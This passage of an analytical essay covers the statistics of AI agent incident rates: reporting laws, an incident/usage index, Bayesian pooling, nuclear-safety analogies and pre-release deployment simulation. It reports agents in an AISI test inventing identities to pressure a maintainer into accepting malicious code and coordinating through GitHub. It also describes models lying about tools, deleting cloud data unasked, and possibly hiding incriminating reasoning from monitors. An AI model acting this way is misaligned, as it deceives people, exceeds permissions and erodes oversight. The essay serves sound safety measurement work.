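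McGregor observes that SB 53 and the AI Act cover only the most serious cases, and that governments have not yet built the infrastructure to collect, analyse and distribute the reports at scale. Reports filed under these laws will probably be most useful for a short list of grave events, where even a handful of reports matters. They will contribute little to estimates of how often agents exceed their permissions without doing great damage. To make the reports comparable with others, the European Commission says it is seeking alignment with the OECD's monitor and common reporting framework.

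### An index of incidents against use

In July 2026, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) published *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report on insuring AI agents written with people from insurers, universities and AI developers. An appendix relates public incident counts to usage to assess whether frontier AI is failing less often per unit of use. The intended measure was similar to road deaths per mile driven, but the available data cannot give an absolute rate, so the analysis compares how fast incidents and usage have grown.

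An index of incidents averages four series, and an index of usage averages five, covering 2023 to 2025. Each series is scaled to start at 1 in 2023, so if lawsuits tripled by 2025, that series ends at 3.

| Series | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| **Incidents** | |
| AI Incident Database entries on generative or frontier AI | Follows press attention |
| OpenAI's moderation notices and actions, and its reports of child abuse material | Rises when the company looks harder, and includes harms it prevented |
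| Anthropic's account bans and reports of child abuse material | Same problem, with no usable starting figure for 2023 |
| Lawsuits over generative or frontier AI | Follows the legal market, mainly in the US |
| **Usage** | |
| Monthly users of Google's Gemini | Ignores how much each person uses it |
| Weekly users of ChatGPT | Same problem |
| Daily messages to ChatGPT | No figure for 2023 |
| Tokens processed by all providers | Inflated by reasoning models and by AI in Google Search |
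| Business spending on access to models, with double weight | Misses models that firms run themselves |

By 2025 the incident index was 3.77 and the usage index was 19.26, so the ratio of incidents to usage had fallen to about 0.196 of its 2023 value, a drop of just over 80 percent. If this ratio measured safety, AI in 2025 would have gone wrong about a fifth as often per unit of use as in 2023.

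Trout and colleagues tested whether any one series was responsible for the fall in the ratio. When they removed each of the nine in turn, the ratio in 2025 ranged from 11.2 percent of its starting value (without ChatGPT's users) to 30.9 percent (without the AI Incident Database). When they removed every possible pair, the ratio still fell in 35 of the 36 cases. The exception came from removing both the AI Incident Database and the lawsuits, which left only the companies' own disclosures in the incident index. The index then rose to 145.8, which the team attributes to the missing data for 2023.

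The appendix reports that the incident index rises from 3.77 to 5.94 when the AI Incident Database is removed. That increase is too large for a simple average, because removing one of four positive series can raise the average by at most a third, which would be about 5.0 here. The way the team filled the gaps in the 2023 data may explain the difference, but the appendix doesn't give enough detail to reproduce the figure. The direction of the trend does not depend on this figure, but the exact percentages should be treated as rough.

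Removing series also can't reveal a bias that several of them share. The test shows that the fall in the ratio doesn't depend on one source, but most versions of the ratio would also fall if the press and the courts both picked up a shrinking share of incidents. For example, if the public record included one incident in ten in 2023 and one in fifty in 2025, the ratio would have dropped by 80 percent without any improvement in AI.

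The comparison closest to a proper rate shows a much smaller fall. It divides OpenAI's moderation actions by ChatGPT's daily messages, which both come from one company. From 2024 to 2025 the actions grew 5.1-fold and the messages 5.8-fold, so the ratio fell by only about 12 percent, while the full index fell by an average of 56 percent a year. Trout and colleagues suggest that OpenAI was getting better at finding violations, which would hide a real improvement. They could be right, but the larger fall could also come mostly from dividing one population's incidents by another's use. For example, they compare the AI Incident Database, which covers both consumers and businesses, with business spending, which grew 25-fold.

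The team acknowledges most of this. They call the incident index a very noisy signal because it mixes actual harms, attempted misuse and legal allegations, and they note that three yearly points are too few to establish a statistical trend. Most of the usage series describe consumers, whereas the report is about agents in businesses, where companies have reasons to hide failures. The ratio also doesn't measure severity. The team argues that the worst incidents are getting worse, from a chatbot inventing a refund policy in 2022 to lawsuits over deaths in 2025. An insurer, or anyone else, could be worse off if the rate falls while severity rises.

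AIUC has a commercial interest in the result. The report argues that insurers can offer cover worth billions for AI agents by 2030, which is easier to believe if agents are becoming more reliable. Many of the co-authors work for insurers and brokers. But an insurer that underestimated the incident rate would lose money on its policies, and the report also warns that AI is becoming harder to insure. AIUC's interest is a good reason for someone else to repeat the exercise, ideally with developers' own usage data.

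Scheming incidents on X grew 4.9-fold over four months. Usage in the index grew about 4.4-fold a year, or roughly 1.6-fold over four months, so scheming seems to have outpaced AI use in general. The index's 80 percent fall and the surge in scheming could both be real, because most of the index reflects people talking to chatbots, while most of the scheming involved agents, whose use may have grown much faster. Using the index's fall to lower a planning figure for agents would be a mistake.

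### Attention, detection and blame

Press attention is the most visible of the factors that can change an incident count when the AI systems themselves have not changed. When AI is in the headlines, reporters cover errors that nobody would have covered in 2023. Later, as such errors become routine, reporters lose interest and the count falls back. Trout and colleagues suspect that this loss of interest now affects the AI Incident Database much more than the extra coverage does, which would make the fall in their ratio look bigger than it is.

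Detection effort is harder to see from outside. A developer that checks twice as many transcripts will find more incidents, perhaps nearly twice as many. A regulator that compares raw counts will then think that developer's product is worse, which gives developers a reason not to look for incidents. The simplest remedy is to have developers report, along with their counts, what share of agent-hours their monitors covered, when those monitors changed, and whether each incident was discovered through a monitor, a user's complaint or another company. If outsiders discover most of a developer's known incidents, its own monitors are probably missing many more.

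Fear of blame discourages companies from recording incidents. McGregor thinks product liability law is the main obstacle, because an incident record documents a harm, which a plaintiff needs to prove. In a lawsuit, a company may have to hand over its candid account of what went wrong and why. He points to March 2026, when a US jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction while plaintiffs in some 2,000 similar suits awaited the result. A company's lawyers might reasonably advise its engineers, who understand its failures best, to write less down.

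Many companies keep what McGregor calls "incident analogues", such as bug reports and user complaints, which describe the same events without calling them harms. These could be a better source than formal incident reports, at least for events that hurt nobody. A developer could count the bug reports that meet the shared definition and submit only that count and the agent-hours. The count would be far less useful to a plaintiff than a written account of each case, though a regulator might want an outside assessor to check a sample of the reports.

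McGregor suggests that governments start with security incidents, because officials and companies have long had routines for sharing information about them. A bill introduced in the US Congress in June 2026, H.R. 9333, would define types of AI incident and seek a path to federal reporting. If security comes first, the earliest decent counts will be of events such as break-ins and stolen credentials. Counts of harm to chatbot users would come later, and their absence until then would not mean that such harm is rare.

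Insurance claims may eventually reveal incidents that companies would otherwise hide for fear of blame, since a company has to report a loss to be paid for it. Insurers also know how many policies they have written, which gives them a rough denominator. Trout and colleagues want them to build a shared database from policyholders' private records and public reports. But most of the risk from agents now falls under cyber and liability policies that do not mention AI, so an insurer could pay for an agent's mistake without recording that an agent made it. Adding a question about this to the claim form would cost very little.

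## Calculating a pooled rate from few events

Even a developer that looks hard for incidents will probably find only a handful of serious ones in a quarter. The usual starting point for such small counts is the Poisson model, which assumes that incidents occur independently of one another and at a constant rate. If a developer's rate is λ incidents per agent-hour and its exposure is T agent-hours, it should expect λT incidents, and the probability of seeing exactly n is

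P(n) = e^(−λT) × (λT)^n / n!

A developer with a true rate of 0.8 incidents per million agent-hours should expect four incidents in 5 million agent-hours. By this formula, it would see one or none about 9 percent of the time and seven or more about 11 percent of the time. A rise from two incidents in one quarter to six in the next would be only weak evidence that its agents had got worse.

The independence assumption fails when agents influence one another, as they did in the attack on Hugging Face.

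The developer knows n and T and wants to estimate λ. The best single estimate is n/T, the rate that makes the observed count most probable. A 95 percent interval gives the range of rates that fit the count reasonably well. Its upper end is the rate at which the chance of n or fewer incidents is 2.5 percent, and its lower end is the rate at which the chance of n or more is 2.5 percent.

When n is zero, the estimate n/T is also zero, but the data still limit how high the rate could plausibly be. The chance of seeing no incidents is e^(−λT), which falls to 5 percent when λT is about 3, so 3/T is a 95 percent upper bound on the rate. For example, a million agent-hours without an incident are compatible with any rate up to 3 per million. To show with the same confidence that it meets a target of 1 per million, a developer would need 3 million agent-hours with no incidents, or about 4.7 million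 with one incident.

### Four developers

These are invented records for four developers over the same period:

| Developer | Incidents | Million agent-hours | Own rate per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | 2 | 4 | 0.50 |
| E | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| F | 5 | 2 | 2.50 |
| G | 1 | 3 | 0.33 |
| All four | 8 | 10 | 0.80 |

If all four have the same true rate, the best estimate is 8 incidents divided by 10 million agent-hours, or 0.8 per million. The 95 percent interval runs from about 0.35 to 1.58, so the upper end is more than four times the lower one. The pooled estimate is still much better than any of them could make alone. D's own interval, for example, runs from 0.06 to 1.81.

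However, full pooling gives F the same rate as G, although F had five times as many incidents in less time. Partial pooling usually uses a gamma distribution to describe how widely developers' rates are spread. The distribution has two parameters, a and b, and its mean is a/b. One can think of it as starting every developer with an imaginary record of a incidents in b agent-hours.

The update takes one line of algebra. The gamma distribution gives each possible rate λ a weight proportional to λ^(a−1) × e^(−bλ). The Poisson probability of a developer's record is proportional to λ^n × e^(−λT). Multiplying the two, as Bayes' rule requires, gives λ^(a+n−1) × e^(−(b+T)λ). This is another gamma distribution, with a + n in place of a and b + T in place of b, so the developer's new estimate is

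(a + n) / (b + T)

With a = 2 and b = 2.5 million agent-hours, the prior mean is 0.8 per million, the same as the pooled rate. The four estimates become:

| Developer | Calculation | Partially pooled rate | 95 percent range |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | (2 + 2) / (2.5 + 4) | 0.62 | 0.17 to 1.35 |
| E | (2 + 0) / (2.5 + 1) | 0.57 | 0.07 to 1.59 |
| F | (2 + 5) / (2.5 + 2) | 1.56 | 0.63 to 2.90 |
| G | (2 + 1) / (2.5 + 3) | 0.55 | 0.11 to 1.31 |

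E's estimated rate is slightly higher than G's, even though E had no incidents and G had one. E ran its agents for only a million hours, so its lack of incidents is weak evidence of a low rate. The weight on a developer's own record is T/(b + T), which is 29 percent for E and 62 percent for D. As a developer's exposure grows, the prior has less effect and the estimate approaches the developer's observed rate.

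F's estimate depends a good deal on the choice of a. Setting a = 2 assumes that about 90 percent of developers have rates between 0.14 and 1.9 per million. With the mean kept at 0.8, the estimate falls to 1.03 if a = 10, which treats the developers as more alike, and rises to 1.85 if a = 1. Fitting a to the four records by maximum likelihood gives a value close to 2, but 1 and 10 fit nearly as well. Four developers are too few to show how much developers differ, and records from ten more companies would help more than another year of data from the same four.

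### How nuclear analysts choose a method

The US nuclear regulator's analysts face the same choice for about 300 kinds of component failure and 49 initiating events, which are upsets that force a reactor to shut down. *Industry-Average Performance for Components and Initiating Events* (Ma, Wierman and Kvarfordt, 2021) gives the current figures. It builds on a report of the same title by Eide, Wierman and colleagues (2007), which engineers usually cite as NUREG/CR-6928.

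For most events, the analysts first try empirical Bayes, which fits the gamma prior to the separate records of all the plants. This uses the data to estimate how alike the plants are, so nobody has to pick a value of a by hand. An adjustment then widens the result because the prior itself came from limited data.

Sometimes the fit fails, often because there are too few events, or it gives an implausibly wide distribution, with a mean more than 10,000 times its 5th percentile. In either case, the analysts pool all the plants and use a Jeffreys prior, a standard choice that assumes very little. For a rate, this prior adds half an event and no exposure, so n events over exposure T give an estimate of (n + 0.5)/T. For the main loss-of-coolant accidents, the analysts start from an expert panel's judgement and update it with the operating record.

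Three events at pressurised-water reactors, the more common of the two American designs, illustrate the methods. The rates are per year of reactor operation.

| Event | Record | Method | Mean rate | 5th to 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General transient (an ordinary upset) | 300 in 596.5 years | Empirical Bayes | 0.518 | 0.14 to 1.09 |
| Steam generator tube rupture | 3 in 1,962.4 years | Pooled, Jeffreys prior | 0.0018 | 0.0006 to 0.0036 |
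| Large loss-of-coolant accident | 0 in 1,096.5 years | Expert prior, updated | 0.0000059 | 0.0000000006 to 0.000027 |

For the general transient, the gamma distribution has a = 2.9 and b = 5.68 reactor-years, so the rate at a single plant probably lies between 0.14 and 1.09 events per reactor-year. Simply pooling the 300 events would give a much narrower 90 percent interval, about 0.46 to 0.55, for the industry's average rate. A business choosing one AI developer would need the wider kind of range, while a regulator predicting the total number of incidents could use the narrower kind.

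The large loss-of-coolant accident has a = 0.3 and b = 51,100 reactor-years. The 1,096.5 observed reactor-years are only about 2 percent of b, so this estimate comes almost entirely from the experts. Without their input, the Jeffreys prior would have given 0.5/1,096.5, or 0.00046 per year, nearly 80 times higher. A reader who saw only "updated with operating data" could easily overestimate how much the data contributed. Anyone who publishes a similar figure for AI should report a and b, so readers can see how much of it is judgement.

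The uncertainty in a pooled rate also depends on how the events are spread across sites. Idaho National Laboratory's *SPAR Initiating Event Data and Results*, a 2007 table, lists three losses of instrument air (the compressed air that works a plant's valves) for each of two reactor designs, in about 350 reactor-years each. No boiling-water plant had more than one loss. The analysts pooled those plants, and the 95th percentile of the resulting distribution was 2.2 times the median. Two of the three pressurised-water events happened at one plant. For that design, the analysts used a much wider distribution, with a 95th percentile 8.4 times the median, although the mean rates for the two designs were almost equal.

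The regulator's analysts have since stopped using that wide distribution. According to Ma and colleagues, it led to excessive uncertainty in the final estimates of how often a reactor core would be damaged. This reason worries me slightly, because an uncertain answer may be the correct one. The reason is easier to defend for nuclear plants, which have decades of records, than it would be for AI developers.

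### Checking the prior, and when not to pool

Both nuclear tables include a warning that analysts should check that an industry-average distribution is consistent with one plant's data before combining the two. The formula (a + n)/(b + T) gives a rate even when they are inconsistent.

The check for developer F is how often a developer drawn from the prior would have five or more incidents in 2 million agent-hours. With a = 2 and b = 2.5 million, the probability is about 7 percent, so F's count is somewhat unusual but doesn't seriously conflict with the prior. If F had had ten incidents, the probability of a count at least that high would be 0.2 percent. The update would then give 2.7 per million, only just over half of F's own rate of 5, and it would be a mistake to use it because either F would not belong in the group or the prior would be too narrow.

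Full pooling does worse. If all four developers had the same rate, F would have five or more of the eight incidents only about 1 percent of the time. This figure somewhat overstates the evidence against a shared rate, because we picked F after seeing that it had the worst record. The chance that any of the four would stand out this much is still only about 2.5 percent, so a single rate of 0.8 for all of them would be hard to defend.

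The opposite mistake is to pool developers because a test found no difference between them. Suppose two developers each log 2 million agent-hours, one with a true rate of 0.5 incidents per million and the other with 1.5, so their expected counts are one and three. A standard test at the 5 percent level would detect this threefold difference only about 8 percent of the time. With so few events, the parties should usually give more weight to what they know about the products than to the test. If F lets its agents administer customers' servers while the other three sell research assistants, the parties should estimate F's rate separately even if the counts look alike. The other three would then have 3 incidents in 8 million agent-hours, or about 0.38 per million, compared with F's 2.5.

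Pooling developers whose true rates differ also produces false trends. If F doubled its agent-hours to 4 million next quarter and had ten incidents, while the other developers' figures stayed the same, the pooled rate would rise from 0.8 to 1.08 even though no developer's agents had become less safe.

### Correcting for unreported incidents

The calculations so far have assumed that the eight recorded incidents are all that occurred. If each incident is detected with probability p, independently of the others, the recorded incidents still follow a Poisson model, but with rate pλ. The corrected estimate of λ is therefore n/(pT).

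| Detection probability | Corrected rate per million | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.8 | 0.35 to 1.58 |
| 50% | 1.6 | 0.7 to 3.2 |
| 10% | 8 | 3.5 to 15.8 |

If the parties know only that p is between 10 and 50 percent, the rate is uncertain by a factor of five before they consider sampling error. More exposure wouldn't reduce this uncertainty, although 80 incidents in 100 million agent-hours would narrow the sampling interval to between about 0.63 and 1.00 per million agent-hours. A record with no detected incidents is also weaker evidence of a low rate, because the upper bound is now 3/(pT). If E would have noticed only a tenth of its incidents, its million hours without a detected incident are compatible with a rate as high as 30 per million.

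The same correction works when some developers detect more of their incidents than others. Suppose that F notices 80 percent of its incidents and the others notice only 20 percent. The parties should then divide by the exposure effectively observed, which is 0.8 million agent-hours for D, 0.2 for E, 1.6 for F and 0.6 for G. The pooled rate is 8/3.2, or 2.5 per million. At that rate, the expected counts are 2, 0.5, 4 and 1.5, and the recorded counts were 2, 0, 5 and 1. F would have five or more of the eight incidents about 36 percent of the time, so better monitoring could fully explain why its rate looked higher.

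Measuring p is therefore worth the money. A developer can plant known violations in its logs and see what share its monitors flag, though planted violations may be easier to spot than real ones. It can also compare two ways of finding incidents. If monitors find 20 incidents, users report 10, and 5 are on both lists, then the monitors caught half of what the users reported. This suggests that p is about 50 percent for the monitors and that there were about 40 incidents in all, 15 of them on neither list. The estimate is valid only if the two methods are independent, but flagrant incidents are more likely to appear on both lists, so the true total is probably higher.

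Errors from misclassifying records can be just as large. For one type of service-water pump, the nuclear analysts' 2015 figures included 2 failures in 16.7 million hours. Ma and colleagues found that the database search had used the wrong category of failure. The corrected search, over somewhat different years, found 100 failures in 25.6 million hours, and the mean rate rose from 0.15 to 4.2 per million hours. A 95 percent interval around the earlier count would have reached only about 0.43 per million hours, because an interval calculated from n and T accounts only for sampling error.

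### Ten test runs out of 122

In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, found that agents had acted against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs of one of its cybersecurity exercises (AISI, *Incident Report*, 2026). In the worst case, an agent invented several identities and used them to pressure the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code, but the maintainer refused.

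Each run either contained an unsanctioned action or didn't, so the natural measure is a proportion, modeled with the binomial distribution instead of the Poisson. The estimate is 10/122, or 8.2 percent, with a 95 percent interval of about 4.5 to 14.4 percent by Wilson's method, a standard one for proportions. AISI also counted 19 separate actions, but some runs contained several, so 19/122 would not be the share of runs with an unsanctioned action.

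Seven models took part, and the overall proportion doesn't describe any of them well:

| Model | Runs | Runs with an unsanctioned action | Share | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 11 to 35% |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 0.5 to 15% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0 to 8% |

If AISI had run Mythos 5 twice as often, the overall proportion would have been higher without any change in the models or their behaviour. This is a clear reason to report the models separately.

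Even these intervals are probably too narrow, because the nine runs were not independent. One agent left messages on GitHub offering to collaborate with others working on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts and files, and later agents found and used them. AISI traces most of the 19 actions to a single sustained line of activity by one Mythos 5 agent. Another 43 runs could easily turn out very differently.

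A larger difficulty is that the test conditions were unlike normal use. AISI had given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, filters that normally block dangerous requests. The task was hard, and in some runs a badly configured prompt led the agent to believe it could not succeed without exceeding the intended scope. Nobody had told the agents not to deceive people. AISI says it cannot yet tell how likely such behaviour is outside testing.

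Here the test conditions probably made failures more frequent than they would be in ordinary use, but tests can also make failures less frequent. Nuclear analysts used to count both tests and real demands when estimating how often the safety valves on reactors' main steam lines fail to close, and they recorded 2 failures in 20,243 demands. Ma and colleagues used an updated study that counted only real demands, with 4 failures in 745, and the estimated failure probability rose from about 0.01 percent to 0.6 percent.

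A developer would have to know what share of its customers' tasks resemble the test before using AISI's 8.2 percent for planning. Applying that rate directly to a million tasks would give an estimate of 82,000 with unsanctioned actions. The estimate falls to 820 if one task in 100 combines open internet access, missing filters and a goal that seems out of reach, and to about eight if only one in 10,000 does. The developer cannot get that share from AISI's runs, but could estimate it from a sample of its own customers' tasks.

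## Measuring rates before release by replaying real use

A developer with a sample of its customers' tasks can give the same tasks to a model it hasn't released yet and count how often the new model misbehaves. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how OpenAI does this, under the name Deployment Simulation:

1. Take a random sample of messages that users recently sent to the current model, each with the conversation leading up to it.
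2. Remove the current model's reply and everything after it.
3. Have the new model reply to the same message.
4. Search the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking, and add any to the list.
5. Have another model, the grader, check each reply for every behaviour on the list, following fixed written instructions. The share of replies that it flags is the forecast.
6. After release, run the same grader on the new model's real replies and compare the two rates.

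If the grader flags 20 of 100,000 simulated replies for harassment, the forecast is 20 per 100,000 replies. The method replays only one reply per conversation, so the old model wrote the earlier ones. In early experiments, the team found no meaningful improvement from simulating several turns.

### How good the forecasts were

The main test was on GPT-5.4 Thinking, which OpenAI released in March 2026. Williams and colleagues forecast its rates for 20 behaviours. Eleven were kinds of disallowed content, such as hate, and most of the others were forms of deception, such as inventing the results of a web search. They also made forecasts for earlier models in hindsight. They used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, some 700,000 of them with GPT-5.4. All the conversations came from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The team left out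 business accounts, the coding agent Codex, conversations with attached files and use through other companies' products, so the rates cover only part of the use of OpenAI's models.

The team registered forecasts before the release, then improved the simulation and registered new ones on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The results below use the second set. Nobody could have tuned those forecasts to fit the outcomes, but they came too late to inform the release decision.

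The median error was a factor of 1.5, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). With an error of that size, a forecast of 10 per 100,000 would go with a real rate of about 15 or about 7. The largest errors were far bigger, as some of the 20 behaviours show (rates are per 100,000 replies):

| Behaviour | Real rate, GPT-5.2 | Forecast, GPT-5.4 | Real rate, GPT-5.4 | Error |
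|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 | None |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.04× |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 | 1.6× |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5× |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.5× |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21× |

The rate of lying about tools tripled between the two models, and the simulation predicted this almost exactly. Calculator hacking, in which a model uses its browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search, also tripled, but the simulation predicted a steep fall. Five of the 20 forecasts were wrong by more than a factor of two, and all five were too low, so a developer planning with them would have prepared for too few incidents.

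The simplest alternative is to assume that the new model will misbehave as often as the last one. The simulation beat this baseline on 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average score was no better. It beat the baseline on 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. However, a no-change forecast is bound to be wrong by at least that much on those behaviours, and a planner can't know in advance which ones they will be.

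The second baseline was OpenAI's usual test, a set of difficult prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. It covers only disallowed content. Over three releases, the rate of such content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of them, and the difficult prompts did so in 7. For GPT-5.4, the simulation also estimated rates more accurately than the difficult prompts did for 6 of 9 behaviours. Williams and colleagues don't treat this last comparison as confirmatory, because they corrected a mistake in the baseline after seeing the outcomes.

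### Where the errors came from

To find the source of the errors, the team also replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. The users and the model were the same as in real use, so any difference in rates beyond chance had to come from the simulation. Flaws in the simulation explained most of the largest errors. With a perfect simulation, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The team suspects the main flaw was that it ran the replays on different software from the system that serves customers, a mismatch it has since fixed.

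The remaining error came from changes in what users ask. For a typical behaviour, the rate varied more during one model's deployment than between successive models, although OpenAI was also adjusting the models' instructions during those months. A planning figure based on last autumn's conversations could therefore be out of date even if the model hasn't changed. The team now thinks it should have used only the most recent conversations.

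OpenAI used the method again for its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), comparing a simulation of the new model with one of GPT-5.5 so that errors common to both would largely cancel. When it replayed GPT-5.5's own conversations, the estimated rates were off by a median factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour. But OpenAI could not fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5, because it had changed the simulation too much since making them. The GPT-5.4 test therefore remained the main evidence that the method can forecast rates nobody has seen yet.

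### Coding agents

Agents are harder to replay because one job can involve hundreds of tool calls, whose results depend on files and websites that may have changed since. Running an unreleased model on live systems could also cause the harm the developer is trying to predict. Williams and colleagues instead had a second language model simulate the tools' responses. This second model could consult the original run, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool calls and read-only network services.

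They tried this on about 120,000 Codex runs by OpenAI employees. A judge model was shown a real run and a simulated one and had to pick the real one. It picked the simulated run 49.5 percent of the time, up from 11.6 percent when the simulator had none of these aids. Guessing would give 50 percent. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the judge picked the simulated run 42 percent of the time. The simulation predicted that Sol would take seriously unwanted actions, such as deleting cloud data without asking, more often than GPT-5.5. OpenAI saw increases of similar size when it monitored employees' real use.

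More recently, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported that Astra received about half as many flags for higher-severity misbehaviour as Sol in a simulation of over 54,000 internal Codex tasks. This result compares two models on employees' work, so it doesn't give an incident rate for customers.

These simulations are probably least reliable for break-outs. The simulator has little information for simulating the result when an agent does something the original agent never tried, such as logging in to an unfamiliar server. Replaying runs one at a time also wouldn't reproduce hundreds of agents influencing one another, as they did before the attack on Hugging Face.

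### What 100,000 replies can show

A sample of 100,000 replies sounds large, but it says little about rare behaviours:

| True rate | Expected events | Chance of seeing none | 95 percent interval if the count is as expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 100 | Practically zero | 81 to 122 per 100,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10 | Less than 0.01% | 4.8 to 18.4 per 100,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 | 37% | 0.03 to 5.6 per 100,000 |
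| 1 in 1 million | 0.1 | 90% | With no events, below about 3 per 100,000 |

A developer that sees no events can conclude from the 3/T bound that the rate is probably below 1 in 33,000, but it can't tell whether the rate is 1 in 100,000 or 1 in 100 million.

Comparing two models takes even more data. Testing at the 5 percent level, a developer can usually detect a rise in a behaviour from 100 to 150 per 100,000 replies with 100,000 replies from each model. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise from 10 to 15, the developer would need about 800,000 replies from each.

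OpenAI says its simulations can't be expected to measure behaviours rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. The search for new kinds of misbehaviour is less sensitive. Williams and colleagues assumed that their automated audit would notice any new type that appeared at least ten times, so even 700,000 conversations could only rule out types more common than about 3 per 100,000. The main evidence for that assumption is that the audit would have caught calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, the model that introduced it.

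Failures below the floor can still be numerous. If a failure occurs once in 10 million messages, a service that handles a billion messages a day would produce 100 such failures daily.

### Extrapolating below the floor

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to estimate such failures from much smaller tests. A model's replies vary, so a prompt it nearly always refuses might still produce dangerous instructions once in 10,000 tries. Each prompt therefore has its own failure probability, and most of the risk often comes from the few prompts with the highest probabilities.

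Let Q(n) be the failure probability that only one prompt in n exceeds. Drawing on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics used for things like record floods, Jones and colleagues assume that for large n

−ln Q(n) = k × n^(−c)

where k and c are constants. They fit the constants to the ten worst prompts in the test and then extend the curve to larger n.

Suppose that in a test of 1,000 prompts (the numbers are invented), Q(100) is 0.0045 percent and Q(1,000) is 0.034 percent. The values of −ln Q are then 10 and 8, so each tenfold increase in n multiplies −ln Q by 0.8. At that rate, −ln Q should be 6.4 for 10,000 prompts and 5.12 for 100,000, which correspond to failure probabilities of 0.17 and 0.6 percent. The developer would expect the worst of 100,000 prompts to cause a failure about once in 170 tries, although the worst prompt in its test did so only about once in 3,000.

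Jones and colleagues tried this on Anthropic's Claude models, with machine-written prompts asking how to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used tests of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest failure probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual value 72 percent of the time and too low 34 percent of the time. The average error was 1.7 on a base-10 logarithmic scale, or a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been far off. Most of these trials measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes little computation. A smaller trial, which sampled whole replies and checked them for a telltale keyword, had an average error of a factor of about 1.5.

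Jones and colleagues extrapolated by at most about three orders of magnitude, and their test prompts always came from the same source as the prompts they were used to make predictions about. Real users change their behaviour when a new model comes out, and attackers adapt on purpose. Jones and colleagues did not test the method under such changes.

The main advance since then has been in measuring each prompt's failure probability. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) alter a model's internal activity so that it gives harmful replies more often. They sample from this unsafe version and weight each harmful reply by the original model's probability of producing it divided by the unsafe version's. If a tenth of the unsafe version's replies are harmful, and the original is a thousand times less likely to give each of them, the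 original's failure probability is about 1 in 10,000. The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than repeatedly asking the original model. But it requires access to the model's weights, and the team tried it only on fairly small open models answering single questions.

Their results also show how much failure rates can depend on wording. They had another model rephrase harmful requests without trying to trick the model being tested. For one request, about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the failure probability of the open model Qwen2.5-7B rose from 0.02 percent to 45 percent. A developer that tests only one wording of each request could easily miss the higher rate.

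Angell and colleagues then used 30 percent of 7,725 rephrased requests and accurately predicted the worst failure probability among the rest. This was an easy test, because the second group was only 2.3 times the size of the first and the random split would have put rewordings of the same request in both. Neither study compared an extrapolated rate with failures in real deployment. For now, extrapolation seems more useful for choosing what to test further than for setting a planning figure.

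### Running the same prompts and graders

If every developer replayed its own traffic, the forecasts would not be comparable, because developers' mixes of tasks differ. Suppose two developers have equally safe models, which misbehave in 20 of every 100,000 coding replies and 2 of every 100,000 other replies. If coding makes up half of one developer's traffic and a tenth of the other's, their overall rates will be 11 and 3.8 per 100,000. Reporting a separate rate for each kind of task would fix much of this problem without anyone sharing private conversations, as long as the developers sort tasks the same way.

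A common set of prompts would remove the difference in users. The best-tested candidate is WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024, whose users agreed to their release in return for free access to ChatGPT. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of them with three GPT-5 models. The resulting estimates differed from real rates by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 using OpenAI's recent conversations. The WildChat estimates also correctly predicted which of two models would do better 63.9 percent of the time. These results are surprisingly good for such old data, but the test covered only OpenAI's models, and WildChat's users were also using ChatGPT.

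*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) reports that errors were about 37 times larger for the six behaviours most closely tied to agents' work, such as lying about tools. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and in 3 percent the user only said hello.

Sheahan and Carroll also ran 15 models from four companies on 10,000 WildChat prompts and had GPT-5.4 judge the replies. For the 11 models that also appeared in published results from Petri, Anthropic's automated alignment test, the two rankings were nearly identical. They acknowledge that an OpenAI judge might favour OpenAI's models. Replacing it with o3, another OpenAI model, barely changed the order. A better check would be to have each company's grader score every company's replies. They also left the definition of misalignment to the judge, because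 companies draw the line in different places. This approach may be good enough for ranking models, but not for estimating a shared rate.

Even a shared grader makes mistakes, and these matter more when the behaviour is rare. If 10 in 100,000 replies are bad, and a grader catches 8 of them but wrongly flags one in 10,000 good replies, it will flag about 18. Comparing forecasts with rates after release won't reveal this error, since the same grader produces both numbers. People need to check samples of both flagged and unflagged replies.

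Graders that look for deception often rely on the model's written reasoning, which companies rarely show to outsiders. On WildChat, hiding this reasoning from the grader raised the average error for misaligned behaviour from a factor of 2.5 to a factor of 3.1, a difference that could be due to chance. The reasoning may also become less informative. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in its reasoning, so part of its apparent improvement in the Codex simulation could come from its misbehaviour being harder to see.

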